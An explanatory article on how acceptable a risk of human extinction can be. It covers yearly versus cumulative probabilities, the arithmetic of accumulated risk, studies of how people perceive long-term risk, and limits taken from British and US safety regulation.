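# How Much Extinction Risk Is Acceptable: Yearly Probabilities, Time Horizons and Accumulated Risk

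## What it means to call a risk of extinction acceptable

The acceptable risk of human extinction is the highest probability of everyone dying that a society could reasonably take on, whether in a year, in a century or through a single act. Physicists, economists and philosophers have published answers ranging from below one in 10²⁰ to one in three. Disagreement about the facts explains only some of that range, and much of the rest comes from people using the same term for different questions.

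Many of the answers are yearly probabilities, which are easy to underestimate. The economist Ng (1991) pointed out in *Should we be very cautious or extremely cautious* that a species with a constant 0.1% chance of extinction each year has a life expectancy of 1,000 years. Under a constant risk, life expectancy is one divided by the yearly probability. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) note in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* that our extinct relative *Homo erectus* lasted over 1.7 million years and that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000. Another 1,000 years would add at most half a percent to our time so far.

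A yearly risk of 0.1% sounds small partly because some people live with it. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, gave about that figure as the yearly risk of death at work for the most exposed groups in industries such as mining, in its public guide *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992). But a miner faces that risk for only thirty or forty years, whereas a species has no retirement age to limit its exposure. After a miner dies, survivors can also make the mine safer, which would be impossible after extinction.

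### Extinction and existential catastrophe

Extinction means the death of all human beings, leaving no descendants. If humans slowly evolved into another species, *Homo sapiens* would disappear, but that would not necessarily be terrible, as Greaves (2023) points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. Greaves adds that only premature extinction is a catastrophe, since the heat death of the universe will eventually end humanity anyway. The probability of extinction over all of time is therefore one, so a limit on the total risk makes sense only up to some date.

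An existential catastrophe is extinction or any other permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, lists three kinds besides extinction. Humanity might never reach technological maturity, might reach it in an irreparably bad form, or might reach it in good condition but later ruin its prospects. A permanent world dictatorship would count, even if the population stayed large. Bostrom describes 10–20% as a fairly typical estimate of total existential risk this century, so the part of that estimate that is extinction can be no higher.

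According to *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a catastrophe would cause extinction only if it killed virtually everyone across all the environments people inhabit and left any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. Human efforts to understand and respond to the threat would also have to fail. By comparison, the 1918 influenza killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population.

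### Yearly and total risk, recurring and one-off risk

Period risk is the probability of extinction within one stated period, such as a year, given that humanity survives until the period begins. Cumulative risk is the probability of extinction at some point in a span of many periods. For example, HSE put the risk of death from five hours of solo rock climbing every weekend at 1 in 100 a year, which is a period risk. Someone who keeps this up for twenty years runs a cumulative risk of about 18%, even though the yearly risk stays the same.

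It also matters whether a risk is recurring or one-off. A recurring risk, or state risk, continues for as long as a situation lasts. Gas in the home, for example, carried a risk of death by fire or explosion of about 1 in a million a year in HSE's figures. A one-off risk, or transition risk, comes from passing through a change or carrying out an act. In childbirth, for example, the mother's average risk of death was about 1 in 10,000 in the same figures.

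Asteroids are a recurring risk, while an experiment that might destroy the planet would be a one-off risk. A yearly limit suits asteroids but fits the experiment poorly, because all of the danger may fall within one afternoon and only the total risk matters. One-off risks can also become a recurring risk if they are repeated. A society that accepts a new 1 in 1,000 risk of extinction every year faces a risk of 0.1% a year, however carefully it judged each one separately.

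### Negligible, tolerable, acceptable, accepted

Someone who calls a risk of extinction "acceptable" may be making any of four claims, and they need different support.

A negligible risk is one small enough to ignore when making a decision. HSE's example is lightning, which gives each person in Britain about a one in ten million chance of being killed each year. People take a few simple precautions and otherwise ignore it. They do not weigh the risk against benefits, since nobody puts up with lightning in order to gain something else.

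A tolerable risk is one that people live with to secure a benefit, trusting that someone is controlling it and will keep reducing it where possible. British safety law requires whoever is responsible for the risk to keep it "as low as reasonably practicable", taking into account the cost of reducing it further. In *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, the safety consultants Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues describe the three regions that assessors usually define. Risks at the top are unacceptable, those at the bottom are broadly acceptable, and those in between are tolerable only if they meet this legal requirement. So anyone who defends an extinction risk in the middle region as tolerable can't rely on its probability alone, and should also explain who is reducing it and how.

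HSE calls a risk "acceptable" only if people will take it "pretty well as it is". The decision scientist Fischhoff (1994), in *Acceptable Risk*, doubts that people accept risks as such, suggesting instead that they choose courses of action that carry risks. A driver may take on extra risk to pass a slow car, or reduce the risk by waiting to drive home until well after the bars close. On this view, whether a probability is acceptable depends on what people gain by taking the risk, so the same figure can be fine in one setting and horrendous in another.

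Fischhoff's own test requires a technology's benefits to outweigh its risks for every member of society. This is much stricter than requiring a gain for society as a whole, and it is especially hard to meet for extinction risks, because everyone on the planet bears them while the gains may go mainly to a few.

If acceptability depends on the alternatives, it seems impossible to set a universal limit. *Approaches to Acceptable Risk* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues, 1980), a study for the US nuclear regulator, concluded that there is "no single all-purpose number" for a society. Its argument still allows a limit for a particular decision, provided that whoever sets it states the options and the values behind it.

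Saying that a risk is negligible is also different from saying that the benefits justify taking it. The physicist Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, examined the safety case for a particle collider that some people feared could destroy the Earth. Supporters of the experiment had assured the public that the risk was negligible. Kent replied that the benefits of research could never show that the risk was negligible. They could at most justify taking a risk that might not be negligible, and the supporters had not argued for that.

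Last, a risk may be accepted only in practice, meaning that people live under it and nobody has removed it. This does not show that the risk is reasonable. Fischhoff contrasts two people living beside a hazardous plant: a middle-aged worker who chose the spot for its cheap housing and easy commute, and a child whose parents could not afford to move when the plant arrived. Only the worker agreed to the risk. *The Epistemology of Technological Risk* argues more generally that two risks of equal size need not be equally acceptable, because it matters whether people who hope to make a fortune endanger themselves or somebody else.

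Most of humanity was in the child's position during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war at between one in three and even. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suppose, purely for illustration, that one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, which gives a risk of at least 1 in 3,000 for that year. Almost nobody had a say in whether to take that risk, and the fact that governments took it is weak evidence that it was reasonable.

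### Estimates and upper bounds

Applying a limit requires comparing it with the actual risk, and published figures for that risk are either estimates or upper bounds. An estimate is a judgement of how large the risk is. An upper bound is a level that the risk very probably does not exceed, though the risk may be far below it.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculated an upper bound for the risk of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, based on humanity having already survived for 200,000 years. They assumed a constant yearly rate μ, so the probability of surviving *t* years is e^(−μt). At a rate of 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of surviving 200,000 years is about one in a million, so they ruled out anything higher with near certainty. If a one-in-ten chance is enough to rule out a rate, the bound falls to 1 in 87,000. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*,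 about two million years ago, lowers it to 1 in 870,000.

These figures differ only because the evidence and the required confidence changed, not because asteroids became rarer. The bound also covers only dangers that have stayed constant or declined over human history, so it excludes nuclear weapons and other dangers that people have invented.

When a decision-maker has only an upper bound on the risk, Kent proposes assuming the worst case and asking whether it would be right to go ahead if the true risk were equal to the bound. If not, the bound alone is not reassuring enough, although it may still help in combination with other arguments. This rule is demanding, because a bound can be high simply for lack of data while the true risk is zero. For the same reason, it would be wrong to report a high bound as a finding of high risk.

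### Why extinction differs from other disasters

People have to rely on bounds and judgement to assess extinction risk because they have no record to learn from. When HSE wrote its guide, traffic killed over 5,000 people a year in Britain, so anyone could work out the danger of the roads and see whether a safety measure helped. Human extinction has never happened, and if it did, nobody would be left to learn from it. Insurance wouldn't work either, because it depends on the many who escape a loss paying the few who suffer it, and extinction would leave nobody to pay or be paid.

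Extinction also cannot be reversed. Bostrom's earlier paper *Existential Risks* distinguishes terminal disasters from endurable ones, which people can recover from or cope with. The two world wars and the 1918 influenza barely show on a graph of world population. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), an economic study of how the prospect of death affects people's patience, finds the same contrast in its models, where reproduction can at least partly offset the risk of individual death but not the risk of extinction. Taleb (2014) would apply the precautionary principle, which puts the burden of proof on those who propose an action, only in extreme cases like this, where the harm is systemic and the ruin could be total and irreversible.

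Extinction also prevents all later generations from existing. The philosopher Derek Parfit, whom Bostrom quotes, compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. Parfit expected most people to see the greater difference between peace and the first war. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because civilization may have barely begun.

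People disagree about how bad early human extinction would be. Greaves notes that it would be enormously bad if the goodness of the world is the sum of welfare across all lives. This is less clear on a person-affecting view, which holds that an outcome matters only through its effects on people who exist or will exist anyway. Some writers think humans do so much harm to other species that early human extinction would be a gain.

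### The four choices behind any threshold

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how artificial intelligence might cause a catastrophe, cautions that an extinction probability can look precise while hiding large differences in time horizon, assumptions and endpoint. The same goes for a risk threshold, the probability above which an activity counts as unacceptable. Anyone who proposes one has to settle four things:

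- The period. A limit of 1 in 10,000 a year allows about a hundred times as much risk as a limit of 1 in 10,000 a century.
- The time horizon, or how far into the future the risk counts.
- Whose interests count. Ng observed that a generation that gives its own welfare more weight than that of its successors will be more willing to gamble with the future.
- What society gains by taking the risk, compared with the alternatives. Ng called it "extremely cautious" to refuse anything that might reduce humanity's chances of survival. That policy would make sense if humanity's expected future welfare were infinite, but Ng argued that it is finite, so a large enough benefit could justify some risk.

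The same yearly probability of extinction can imply different total risks, depending on the period considered. If the risk is a constant 1 in 10,000 a year, a minister concerned with present voters and the next thirty years would count a total risk of about 0.3%. Over 100,000 years, the same yearly risk makes extinction almost certain.

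## How a small yearly risk adds up

Both of those totals come from one short formula, which multiplies chances of survival instead of adding up chances of death. Suppose the risk of extinction is *p* each year. To get through two years, humanity has to survive the first and then the second, which has a probability of (1 − p) × (1 − p). The chance of surviving *n* years is therefore (1 − p)ⁿ, and the cumulative risk is

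1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the risk of extinction is 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving 1,000 years is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%, so the cumulative risk is about 63%. Adding up the yearly risks would give 100%, which is too high because humanity can go extinct in year 900 only if it has survived until then. Adding works well enough while the total is small. Over ten years, it gives 1%, and the exact figure is 0.996%.

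When *p* is small, the chance of surviving *t* years is very close to e^(−pt), which gives a handier version:

1 − e^(−pt)

This version treats the danger as present at every instant, so *p* becomes a hazard rate, the instantaneous rate of extinction per unit of time. For a yearly risk of 1% over a century, the two formulas give 63.4% and 63.2%. They differ more at higher risks, but the difference doesn't change the conclusion that a yearly risk of 10% is too high.

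The table shows the cumulative risk if the yearly risk never changes.

| Yearly risk | 10 years | 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years | 1 million years | 1 billion years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
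| 1 in 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 63% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 9.5% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.00001% | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.01% | 1.0% | over 99.99% |

When the yearly risk is small, the cumulative risk depends almost entirely on the yearly risk multiplied by the number of years. A risk of 1% a year for a century is therefore about as dangerous as 0.1% a year for a millennium. In both cases the product is one, which gives a cumulative risk of about 63%.

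Over ten years, the accumulated risk looks small in nearly every row. A yearly risk of 1 in a million, which was HSE's figure for death from gas in the home, adds up to only about 1% over 10,000 years. But a species that faced it for 1.7 million years, about as long as *Homo erectus* lasted, would have only an 18% chance of surviving.

### Half-life and life expectancy

Life expectancy and half-life also describe a constant risk, and neither requires choosing a time horizon. Ng shows that weighting each possible date of extinction by its probability and adding up the results gives a life expectancy of 1/r for a constant rate *r*. The half-life is the time humanity has an even chance of surviving. Setting e^(−rx) equal to one half and solving for *x* gives 0.693/r. At 0.1% a year, life expectancy is 1,000 years and the half-life is 693 years.

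The half-life is shorter than the life expectancy because a few very long futures pull up the average. At a risk of 0.1% a year, humanity has a life expectancy of 1,000 years but only a 37% chance of lasting that long, and about a 5% chance of lasting more than 3,000 years. The life expectancy therefore sounds slightly too optimistic, since humanity is slightly more likely than not to be extinct within 700 years.

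A species under a constant yearly risk also differs from a person in having no typical age of death. As Ng notes, a person is very likely to die between about 65 and 85, and someone who has reached 40 faces a different curve from a newborn. For the species, having survived forty years would in itself make virtually no difference to its prospects. If it survived 693 years at a yearly risk of 0.1%, its half-life would still be 693 years, because past survival neither lowers nor raises the risk.

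Ng used these consequences to judge which rates were believable. A rate of 1% a year would give humanity a less than 37% chance of surviving the next century and a less than 0.01% chance of surviving the next thousand years. That seemed too pessimistic to Ng, who in 1991 suggested a rate of perhaps 0.01%. Even this rate implies a half-life of only 6,930 years, roughly the time since people began to build cities. At 0.001% a year, humanity would have a better than 90% chance of lasting 10,000 years.

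### Working back from a total

The formula can also convert a limit on cumulative risk into a limit on yearly risk. To keep the cumulative risk below *R* over *n* years, the yearly risk must stay below 1 − (1 − *R*)^(1/*n*), which is close to *R*/*n* when *R* is small.

| Highest total risk | Yearly limit for a century | Yearly limit for 10,000 years | Yearly limit for a billion years |
|---|---|---|---|
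| 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 billion |
| 10% | 1 in 950 | 1 in 95,000 | 1 in 9.5 billion |
| 50% | 1 in 145 | 1 in 14,400 | 1 in 1.4 billion |

The yearly limit depends far more on the time horizon than on the total risk someone will accept. Accepting a 50% total chance of extinction rather than 1% raises the yearly limit by a factor of only about 70, while extending the horizon from a century to a billion years lowers it by a factor of ten million. Two people who agree that humanity should accept a total risk of at most 1% could therefore propose yearly limits of 1 in 10⁴ and 1 in 10¹¹. Whether decisions should be based on the total risk over such a long span is discussed later.

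A limit on total risk also has to cover the whole period rather than restart each century. If the limit is 1% per century and the risk reaches it every time, the cumulative risk over 10,000 years is 63%.

### Limits as a shared budget

So far *p* has stood for the combined risk from all sources. But regulators usually assess one activity at a time, so they can approve several activities whose risks are acceptable individually but too high in total.

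If ten unrelated dangers each carried a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 10,000, each would pose a risk of just under 1% over a century. Ten separate regulators, each applying a 1% limit to one danger, could therefore accept them all. But humanity has to survive all ten, and their combined risk is about 0.1% a year, or 9.5% over the century. To keep the total to 1%, the ten dangers would have to average 1 in 100,000 a year each.

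The risks can add up to a problem even if the dangers are related. If one world war could bring on several of the dangers together, the ten risks overlap and the total is lower than their sum. If all ten would strike in exactly the same circumstances, the total is only 1%. The total can never be higher than the sum, so anyone who doesn't know how the risks interact can use the sum as an upper limit.

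Every source of extinction risk counts toward the same 1% limit for the century, so more risk from one source leaves less room for the others. This includes one-off risks. If scientists ran a single experiment with a 0.5% chance of ending humanity, it would use up half the century's limit, and all other risks combined would have to stay below about 1 in 20,000 a year.

A budget has awkward features that a simple limit avoids:

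- Somebody has to decide what counts as one source. If the rule is 1 in 10,000 for each project, a developer can split a large project into ten smaller ones and get ten allowances.
- Nature may already have spent some of the money. If the natural rate were as high as the lowest upper bound from Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, 1 in 870,000 a year, natural causes alone would bring the risk over 10,000 years to 1.1%, and a budget of 1% would be gone before anyone had built anything.
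- The order of spending matters. A source that arrives late may find nothing left, even if it is safer and more useful than those that came first.

People can avoid the second difficulty by limiting only the risk that human activity adds to the background risk from all other sources. That is reasonable, since no rule can forbid an asteroid impact. But a limit on added risk alone no longer guarantees any particular chance of survival.

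### When the rate changes

The table assumes that the danger stays the same for up to a billion years, which is implausible. If the rate changes, the chance of surviving the whole period is e^(−*H*), where *H* is the sum of the rates in every year. When the rate is constant, *H* equals *pt*.

Suppose the risk is 0.1% a year for the first century, half of that for the second century, half again for the third, and so on. The first century contributes 0.1 to *H*, the second 0.05 and the third 0.025. However many centuries follow, the sum never exceeds 0.2. Humanity therefore has a chance of e^(−0.2), or 82%, of surviving for ever. If the rate declines smoothly instead of dropping once a century, the chance is 87%. ("For ever" is an idealisation, since the heat death of the universe will still arrive. It means that these particular dangers never finish humanity off.)

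In the version with steps, half of all the danger humanity will ever face falls in the first century. The risk of extinction is 9.5% in that century and, if humanity survives it, another 9.5% over all later centuries combined.

This result depends on the rate falling all the way to zero. Suppose it halves every century as before but stops falling at 1 in a million a year, after about 1,000 years. Humanity would still have an 82% chance of surviving those 1,000 years, but its chance of lasting a million years would be about 30%, and its chance of lasting ten million would be about 1 in 27,000. Any floor above zero makes eventual extinction certain, because the running total of yearly risks grows without limit.

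Even if the yearly risk falls toward zero, extinction is still certain eventually if the risk falls too slowly. Suppose the risk is 1 in 1,000 today, 1 in 2,000 after a thousand years, 1 in 3,000 after two thousand, and so on. The sum of the yearly risks still grows without limit. The chance of surviving *t* years is 1,000/(1,000 + t), which is 50% after 1,000 years and 10% after 9,000, and keeps approaching zero.

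Two risks that start at the same yearly rate can add up to very different totals over time if one of them grows. If the risk starts at 1 in 10,000 a year and grows by 1% annually, the total for the first century is 1.7%, not much above the 1% for a constant rate. Over 500 years, the total is about 76%, compared with 5% for a constant rate.

Ng drew three possible curves for humanity's chance of survival. In the first, it declines at a uniform rate. In the second, humanity is especially vulnerable for the next thousand years or so and fairly safe afterwards, an idea now known as the time of perils. In the third, humanity is pretty safe until the Sun runs out. Ng saw no strong enough reason to believe the second or third. Nuclear war is a danger now, but something much more destructive may appear in a thousand years, and people may have moved to a planet around a younger star by the time the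 Sun fails. Given this uncertainty, Ng thought a uniform rate was the most appropriate expectation. It also makes the mathematics much simpler.

Assuming a constant rate is convenient, but uncertainty is a poor reason to do it. Not knowing the rate is different from knowing that it is constant, and the two lead to different estimates of accumulated risk.

### When nobody knows the rate

Suppose the yearly risk is constant but unknown, and is equally likely to be 0.2% or zero. The average is 0.1%, so the risk for the coming year is the same as if the rate were known to be 0.1%. Over a century, the cumulative risks are still close, at 9.1% for the unknown rate and 9.5% for the known one, but the gap then widens. Over 1,000 years they are 43% and 63%, and over all time they are 50% and 100%.

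Uncertainty about a constant rate of risk behaves like a falling rate. Suppose there are many worlds, half of them dangerous and half perfectly safe. The dangerous ones die off early, so after 1,000 years only about 12% of the surviving worlds are still in danger. The average risk among survivors has fallen from 0.1% a year to about 0.02%, even though the risk in each world has stayed the same.

This offers only limited comfort, because the 43% reflects uncertainty about whether people are in a safe world or in one where the risk over 1,000 years is 86%.

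The comparison above used the average yearly rate, but people often work with the rate they consider most likely, which can greatly understate the total risk when the rate is uncertain. Suppose a panel of experts is 90% confident that the yearly risk is 1 in a million, but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 1 in 1,000. If the panel used only the more likely rate, it would report a risk of 0.1% over 1,000 years. The correct total is 6.4%, about 64 times as much, and nearly all of it comes from the less likely rate. So a yearly best estimate that comfortably meets a limit may not be enough. A decision-maker also needs to know how high the risk would be if the estimate were wrong, and how probable that is.

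### What past survival shows

Humanity's survival so far can help narrow down an unknown extinction rate, as it did for natural causes. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues based their bounds on reasoning that simplifies to a rule of thumb. If we dismiss any yearly rate that would have given humanity less than a one in ten chance of surviving *T* years, then surviving that long rules out rates above about 2.3/*T*.

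A short record rules out very little. People have lived with nuclear weapons for 81 years, since 1945, and by the same rule this excludes only a yearly extinction risk from them above about 2.8%. If the risk had been 1% a year, humanity would still have had a 44% chance of surviving this long. At 0.1% a year the chance would have been 92%, close to the 100% chance at zero risk, even though those two rates imply very different futures. Someone who began with even odds between a yearly risk of 0.2% and a risk of zero would, after 81 years of survival, still give the 0.2% rate a 46% chance.

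A count of years survived also leaves out near misses, so 1962, the year of the Cuban missile crisis, counts the same as a year in which nothing happened. People can learn more about a new danger from crises, false alarms and accidents than from survival alone, but they have to judge how likely each incident was to escalate.

Survival is weaker evidence of a low natural risk because only survivors can look back, however large the danger was. A long record is still useful evidence, though. If the natural risk were 1 in 1,000 a year, nearly everyone who ever looked back would belong to a species only a few thousand years old, and a history of 200,000 years would be extremely rare.

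A run of years without a catastrophe can justify a lower estimate of the yearly risk, but it doesn't show that the danger has passed. Surviving those years does not itself make the next one safer.

### Why yearly figures mislead

Most people do not do this arithmetic in their heads, and many who try get it wrong. *Narrative visualizations* (2025), a paper on how to depict accumulating risks, cites earlier research which found that people underestimate cumulative risk on average. That average may include many people who underestimate it severely and others who slightly overestimate it. The paper also notes that people can find the correct total so implausible that they start to doubt the data.

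The classic example is seat belts, which few American motorists wore in the 1970s, although most knew that they worked. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage*, suspected that drivers were thinking about one trip at a time. They estimated that about 1 in 3.5 million trips ended in a fatal accident and 1 in 100,000 in a disabling injury. Hardly anyone would put up with discomfort to avoid such small risks. But an average American made about 800 trips a year, or 40,000 over fifty years of driving. The formula at the start of this section then gives a lifetime risk of about 1% for death and 33% for at least one disabling injury.

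They then tried the two descriptions on 79 people, mostly students, who had answered an advertisement in the University of Oregon newspaper. One randomly chosen group received the odds for a single trip, and the other the odds for 40,000 trips. In the single-trip group, 10% expected the information to change their use of seat belts, while 39% of the 40,000-trip group expected to wear them more. Among the first group, 54% supported a law requiring seat belts or air bags, compared with 78% of the second.

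The two groups read different advice as well as different numbers. The single-trip group read that wearing a belt was "just not necessary", and the lifetime group read that it was "quite important". This may explain some of the gap. The study also measured only what people expected to do, not what they did. Slovic and colleagues were unsure that people's intentions to wear a belt would last, since every safe trip without one rewards the driver for not wearing it.

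Schwalm and Slovic (1982), in *Development and Test of a Motivational Approach and Materials for Increasing Use*, gave the idea a harder test for the US Department of Transportation. They divided 285 people into eight groups. Five groups received television messages, radio messages or both about the one in three lifetime chance of serious injury. The other three saw a film of crash survivors praising seat belts, a film about drunk driving, or nothing.

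In the lifetime-risk groups, the share of people who later reported an increase in belt use was 8 to 29 percentage points higher than the share who reported a decrease. In the group that received no message, slightly more people reported a decrease than an increase. But the lifetime figures may not explain the difference, because the group shown the drunk-driving film, which didn't mention belts, had a 14-point gap, larger than in either group that had only heard a lifetime message on the radio. Schwalm and Slovic also observed that actual belt use rose dramatically during the experiment, but they could not attribute the rise to any particular message and suspected that the experimental situation itself had influenced people.

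#### Floods over one year and over decades

Later researchers used floods, a cleaner test because the same yearly risk can be stated over any period without adding advice. Keller, Siegrist and Gutscher (2006), in *The Role of the Affect and Availability Heuristics in Risk Communication*, asked people how risky it would be to live in a place that might flood. The results below come from their paper's tables, as reproduced in Yadav's student presentation, *Interpretation of Risk Communication using Affect and Availability Heuristics*. Higher numbers mean more perceived risk.

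| Description of the same flood risk | Average rating | People |
|---|---|---|
| 1% each year | 2.72 | 39 |
| One flood every 100 years on average | 3.59 | 51 |
| 33% within 40 years | 3.91 | 46 |
| 55% within 80 years | 3.71 | 41 |

All four descriptions refer to the same danger, but people found the yearly percentage clearly the least worrying. The gap between the one-year and 40-year descriptions was about as large as the typical spread of answers within a group. A 55% risk within 80 years seemed no worse to people than 33% within 40, so they were not simply responding to the size of the percentage.

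A second study, with over 1,500 people, again found that a figure for 30 years seemed riskier than a figure for one year, but the gap was much smaller, at roughly a third of the typical spread in ratings. The first study's small groups may partly explain its large effect. In a third study, Keller and colleagues showed some participants photographs of flooded houses and others neutral pictures. Among those who saw neutral pictures, changing the period from one year to 30 raised the average rating from 2.22 to 3.38. Keeping the yearly figure but showing flooded houses raised it only to 2.95. Each group had fewer than 25 people, so the study is weak evidence that a longer period raises perceived risk more than the photographs do, but it suggests that the two effects are at least comparable.

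#### Does the longer period change what people do?

People can perceive more risk without giving anything up, so Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther (2020), in *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events*, tested whether they would pay to avoid it. They ran six online experiments in which participants had a chance of being paid according to their choices. In the first, each of 1,076 people had $95 and could either give up 45 cents for certain or take a 1% chance of losing $45. Half were told that the chance of a loss was 1% per round, and half were told that it was 26% over 30 rounds. The 30-round figure raised the share who chose the safe option by about 12 percentage points, from a base of 58%.

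When the researchers described the safe option as flood insurance, the increase was about 15 points. It was similar when losses carried over from one round to the next, and it lasted through 15 rounds of experience, even though people often stop paying attention to stated odds after a few rounds without a disaster. Among people in flood-prone American counties, the increase was only 6 points, perhaps because 72% of them already bought insurance when they saw the yearly figure.

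Not every later study found this effect. In an online experiment, Robinson, Botzen and colleagues (2021), in *Risk communication nudges and flood insurance demand*, also restated a low flood probability as a cumulative one, but found no significant effect on average. Demand for insurance generally rose among younger homeowners and fell among older ones. Older owners may reasonably care less about what happens over several decades, although the average could also differ from earlier results for other reasons. On balance, stating the risk over a longer period seems to have a modest effect on many people, and for some of them the effect is the opposite of the one intended.

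In one of two experiments that bear more directly on very small risks, Chaudhry and colleagues stated the same 1% yearly risk as a probability over 5, 10, 30 or 200 years. Each version raised insurance purchases by 14 to 17 points compared with the yearly figure, with no detectable difference between them, even though the stated probability ranged from about 5% to 87%. Some people also seem to have thought the risk fell once the stated period ended. Purchases dipped just after round five among those given the 5-year figure and just after round ten among those given the 10-year figure, although their risk had not changed.

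In the other experiment, the researchers varied the probability and the period separately. Fewer than 40% of people bought insurance when shown a 1% chance of a flood over ten years, compared with more than 55% when shown a 10% chance over the same period. A yearly risk of 0.1% adds up to about 1% over ten years, so presenting it over a decade may not be enough to get people's attention. Chaudhry and colleagues suggest presenting it as 18% over 200 years instead. This works less well for rarer dangers, because a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 comes to just 2% over 200 years, and longer periods may seem irrelevant to people.

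Floods and car crashes are also much easier to imagine than extinction, and people can buy insurance against a flood. The closest parallel to extinction in these experiments may be an earlier farm-management game that Slovic and colleagues describe. Players could insure against five natural hazards, all with the same expected loss and $500 premium. When a hazard had a 25% chance of costing $1,980, 73% of players bought insurance. When it had a 0.2% chance of costing $247,500, only 33% did, although that loss would have cost them the farm.

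Both long and short periods can mislead. A campaigner can make almost any risk look like certain doom by choosing a long enough period, and a developer can make the same risk look negligible by choosing a short one. For example, a yearly extinction risk of 0.1% is also a daily risk of about 1 in 365,000. Chaudhry and colleagues tested a remedy by giving some people in flood-prone counties both the yearly and the 30-year figure. Averaged over all rounds, these people bought insurance 3 percentage points more often than those who saw only the yearly figure, and about 2 points less often than those who saw only the 30-year figure. Seeing the yearly figure alongside the 30-year one therefore reduced the larger number's effect without eliminating it.

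## Limits taken from industrial safety and natural hazards

Someone looking for a limit on risk can start with the risks people already run. In 1969, the American engineer Chauncey Starr, in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, tried to turn this idea into numbers. Starr argued that society balances the benefits of technology against its harms by trial and error, correcting its mistakes as it goes. If so, accident records should reveal how much risk people accept. Starr drew three tentative conclusions from them:

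- People accept about 1,000 times as much risk from activities they choose as from those imposed on them.
- The acceptable risk rises with roughly the cube of the benefit, so twice the benefit would justify eight times the risk.
- People judge other risks against the risk of dying from disease.

Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, reanalysed Starr's data and found that his results depended too heavily on his assumptions. Starr's rule that acceptable risk rises with the cube of the benefit came partly from miners' wages, which rose with the danger. But miners would earn something even for safe work, and once Otway and Cohen subtracted $2 an hour to account for this, risk rose roughly in proportion to pay. Starr had also valued electricity at about $1,000 per American, while another reasonable method gave only $100. Under a cube rule, that difference alone would change the acceptable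 risk by a factor of 1,000.

Even with better data, the method would not suit extinction, because it relies on trial and error and no one would survive to learn from the mistake. Disease is also an unsuitable yardstick for extinction risk. HSE puts the background risk of death at about 1 in 100 a year, averaged over a lifetime. A population can survive that death rate because births replace the dead, but a species with the same yearly risk of extinction would probably die out within a century.

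### Limits on the risk to one person

Safety regulators also look at what people already tolerate, but they add the fairness principle that everyone has a right to some minimum level of protection, whatever others might gain by exposing them to danger. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) gives upper limits for the yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who bear a risk "in the wider interest of society". HSE regards a yearly risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable for both groups.

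HSE calls these figures guidelines and admits that the upper limits "rarely bite". The upper limits reflect international agreements and the activities that are hardest to control, and most industries stay well below them. In 1999/2000, for example, about 1 in 14,600 British workers in mining and quarrying died in accidents at work. The limits therefore reflect what the most dangerous industries could achieve more than what the people at risk would agree to.

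The framework is still in use. HSE states that its principles have not changed, and in June 2025 it announced that it was moving the framework to web pages and did not intend to change the principles. Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, also treats the framework as central to its decisions.

HSE is stricter about new exposures. It advises against most new housing near a chemical plant if the risk to a resident would exceed 10 in a million a year, a tenth of the general limit for the public. It reasons that refusing permission costs relatively little, whereas making an existing site safer can be expensive. The same reasoning would support a stricter limit for a technology not yet built than for one that society already depends on.

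In the United States, the best-known figure is one in a million. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (Johnson, 2016) reports that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Food and Drug Administration often act when a private company's activity has a one in a million chance of killing a person. For cancer, the figure usually refers to risk over a whole lifetime. The EPA's 1990 rule for cleaning up hazardous waste sites generally aims for an added lifetime cancer risk between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. Spread over 70 years, a one in a million lifetime risk is about 1 in 70 million a year, which is far stricter than HSE's figure of one in a million a year. According to the Open University, a one in a million estimate of this kind is an upper bound.

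The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1986 safety goals, which were still its policy in the early 2020s, define acceptable risk relative to the risks people already face. A reactor should add no more than 0.1% to a neighbour's risk of accidental death, and no more than 0.1% to the risk of death from cancer for people living nearby. By the Commission's figures for those existing risks, the limits were about 1 in 2 million a year for accidental death and 1 in 500,000 a year for death from cancer. The goals describe how safe reactors should be in general and are not a legal limit for each plant.

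*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* cites a US aviation limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing. Humanity would be exposed to extinction risk continuously rather than for the few hours of a flight, so the same hourly limit would allow a risk of about 1 in 114,000 a year.

The table shows what would happen if someone used each of these figures as a constant limit on extinction risk.

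| Limit | Yearly risk | Total risk over 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| HSE, workers | 1 in 1,000 | over 99.99% |
| HSE, public | 1 in 10,000 | 63% |
| US aviation, applied every hour | 1 in 114,000 | 8.4% |
| HSE, broadly acceptable | 1 in 1 million | 1.0% |
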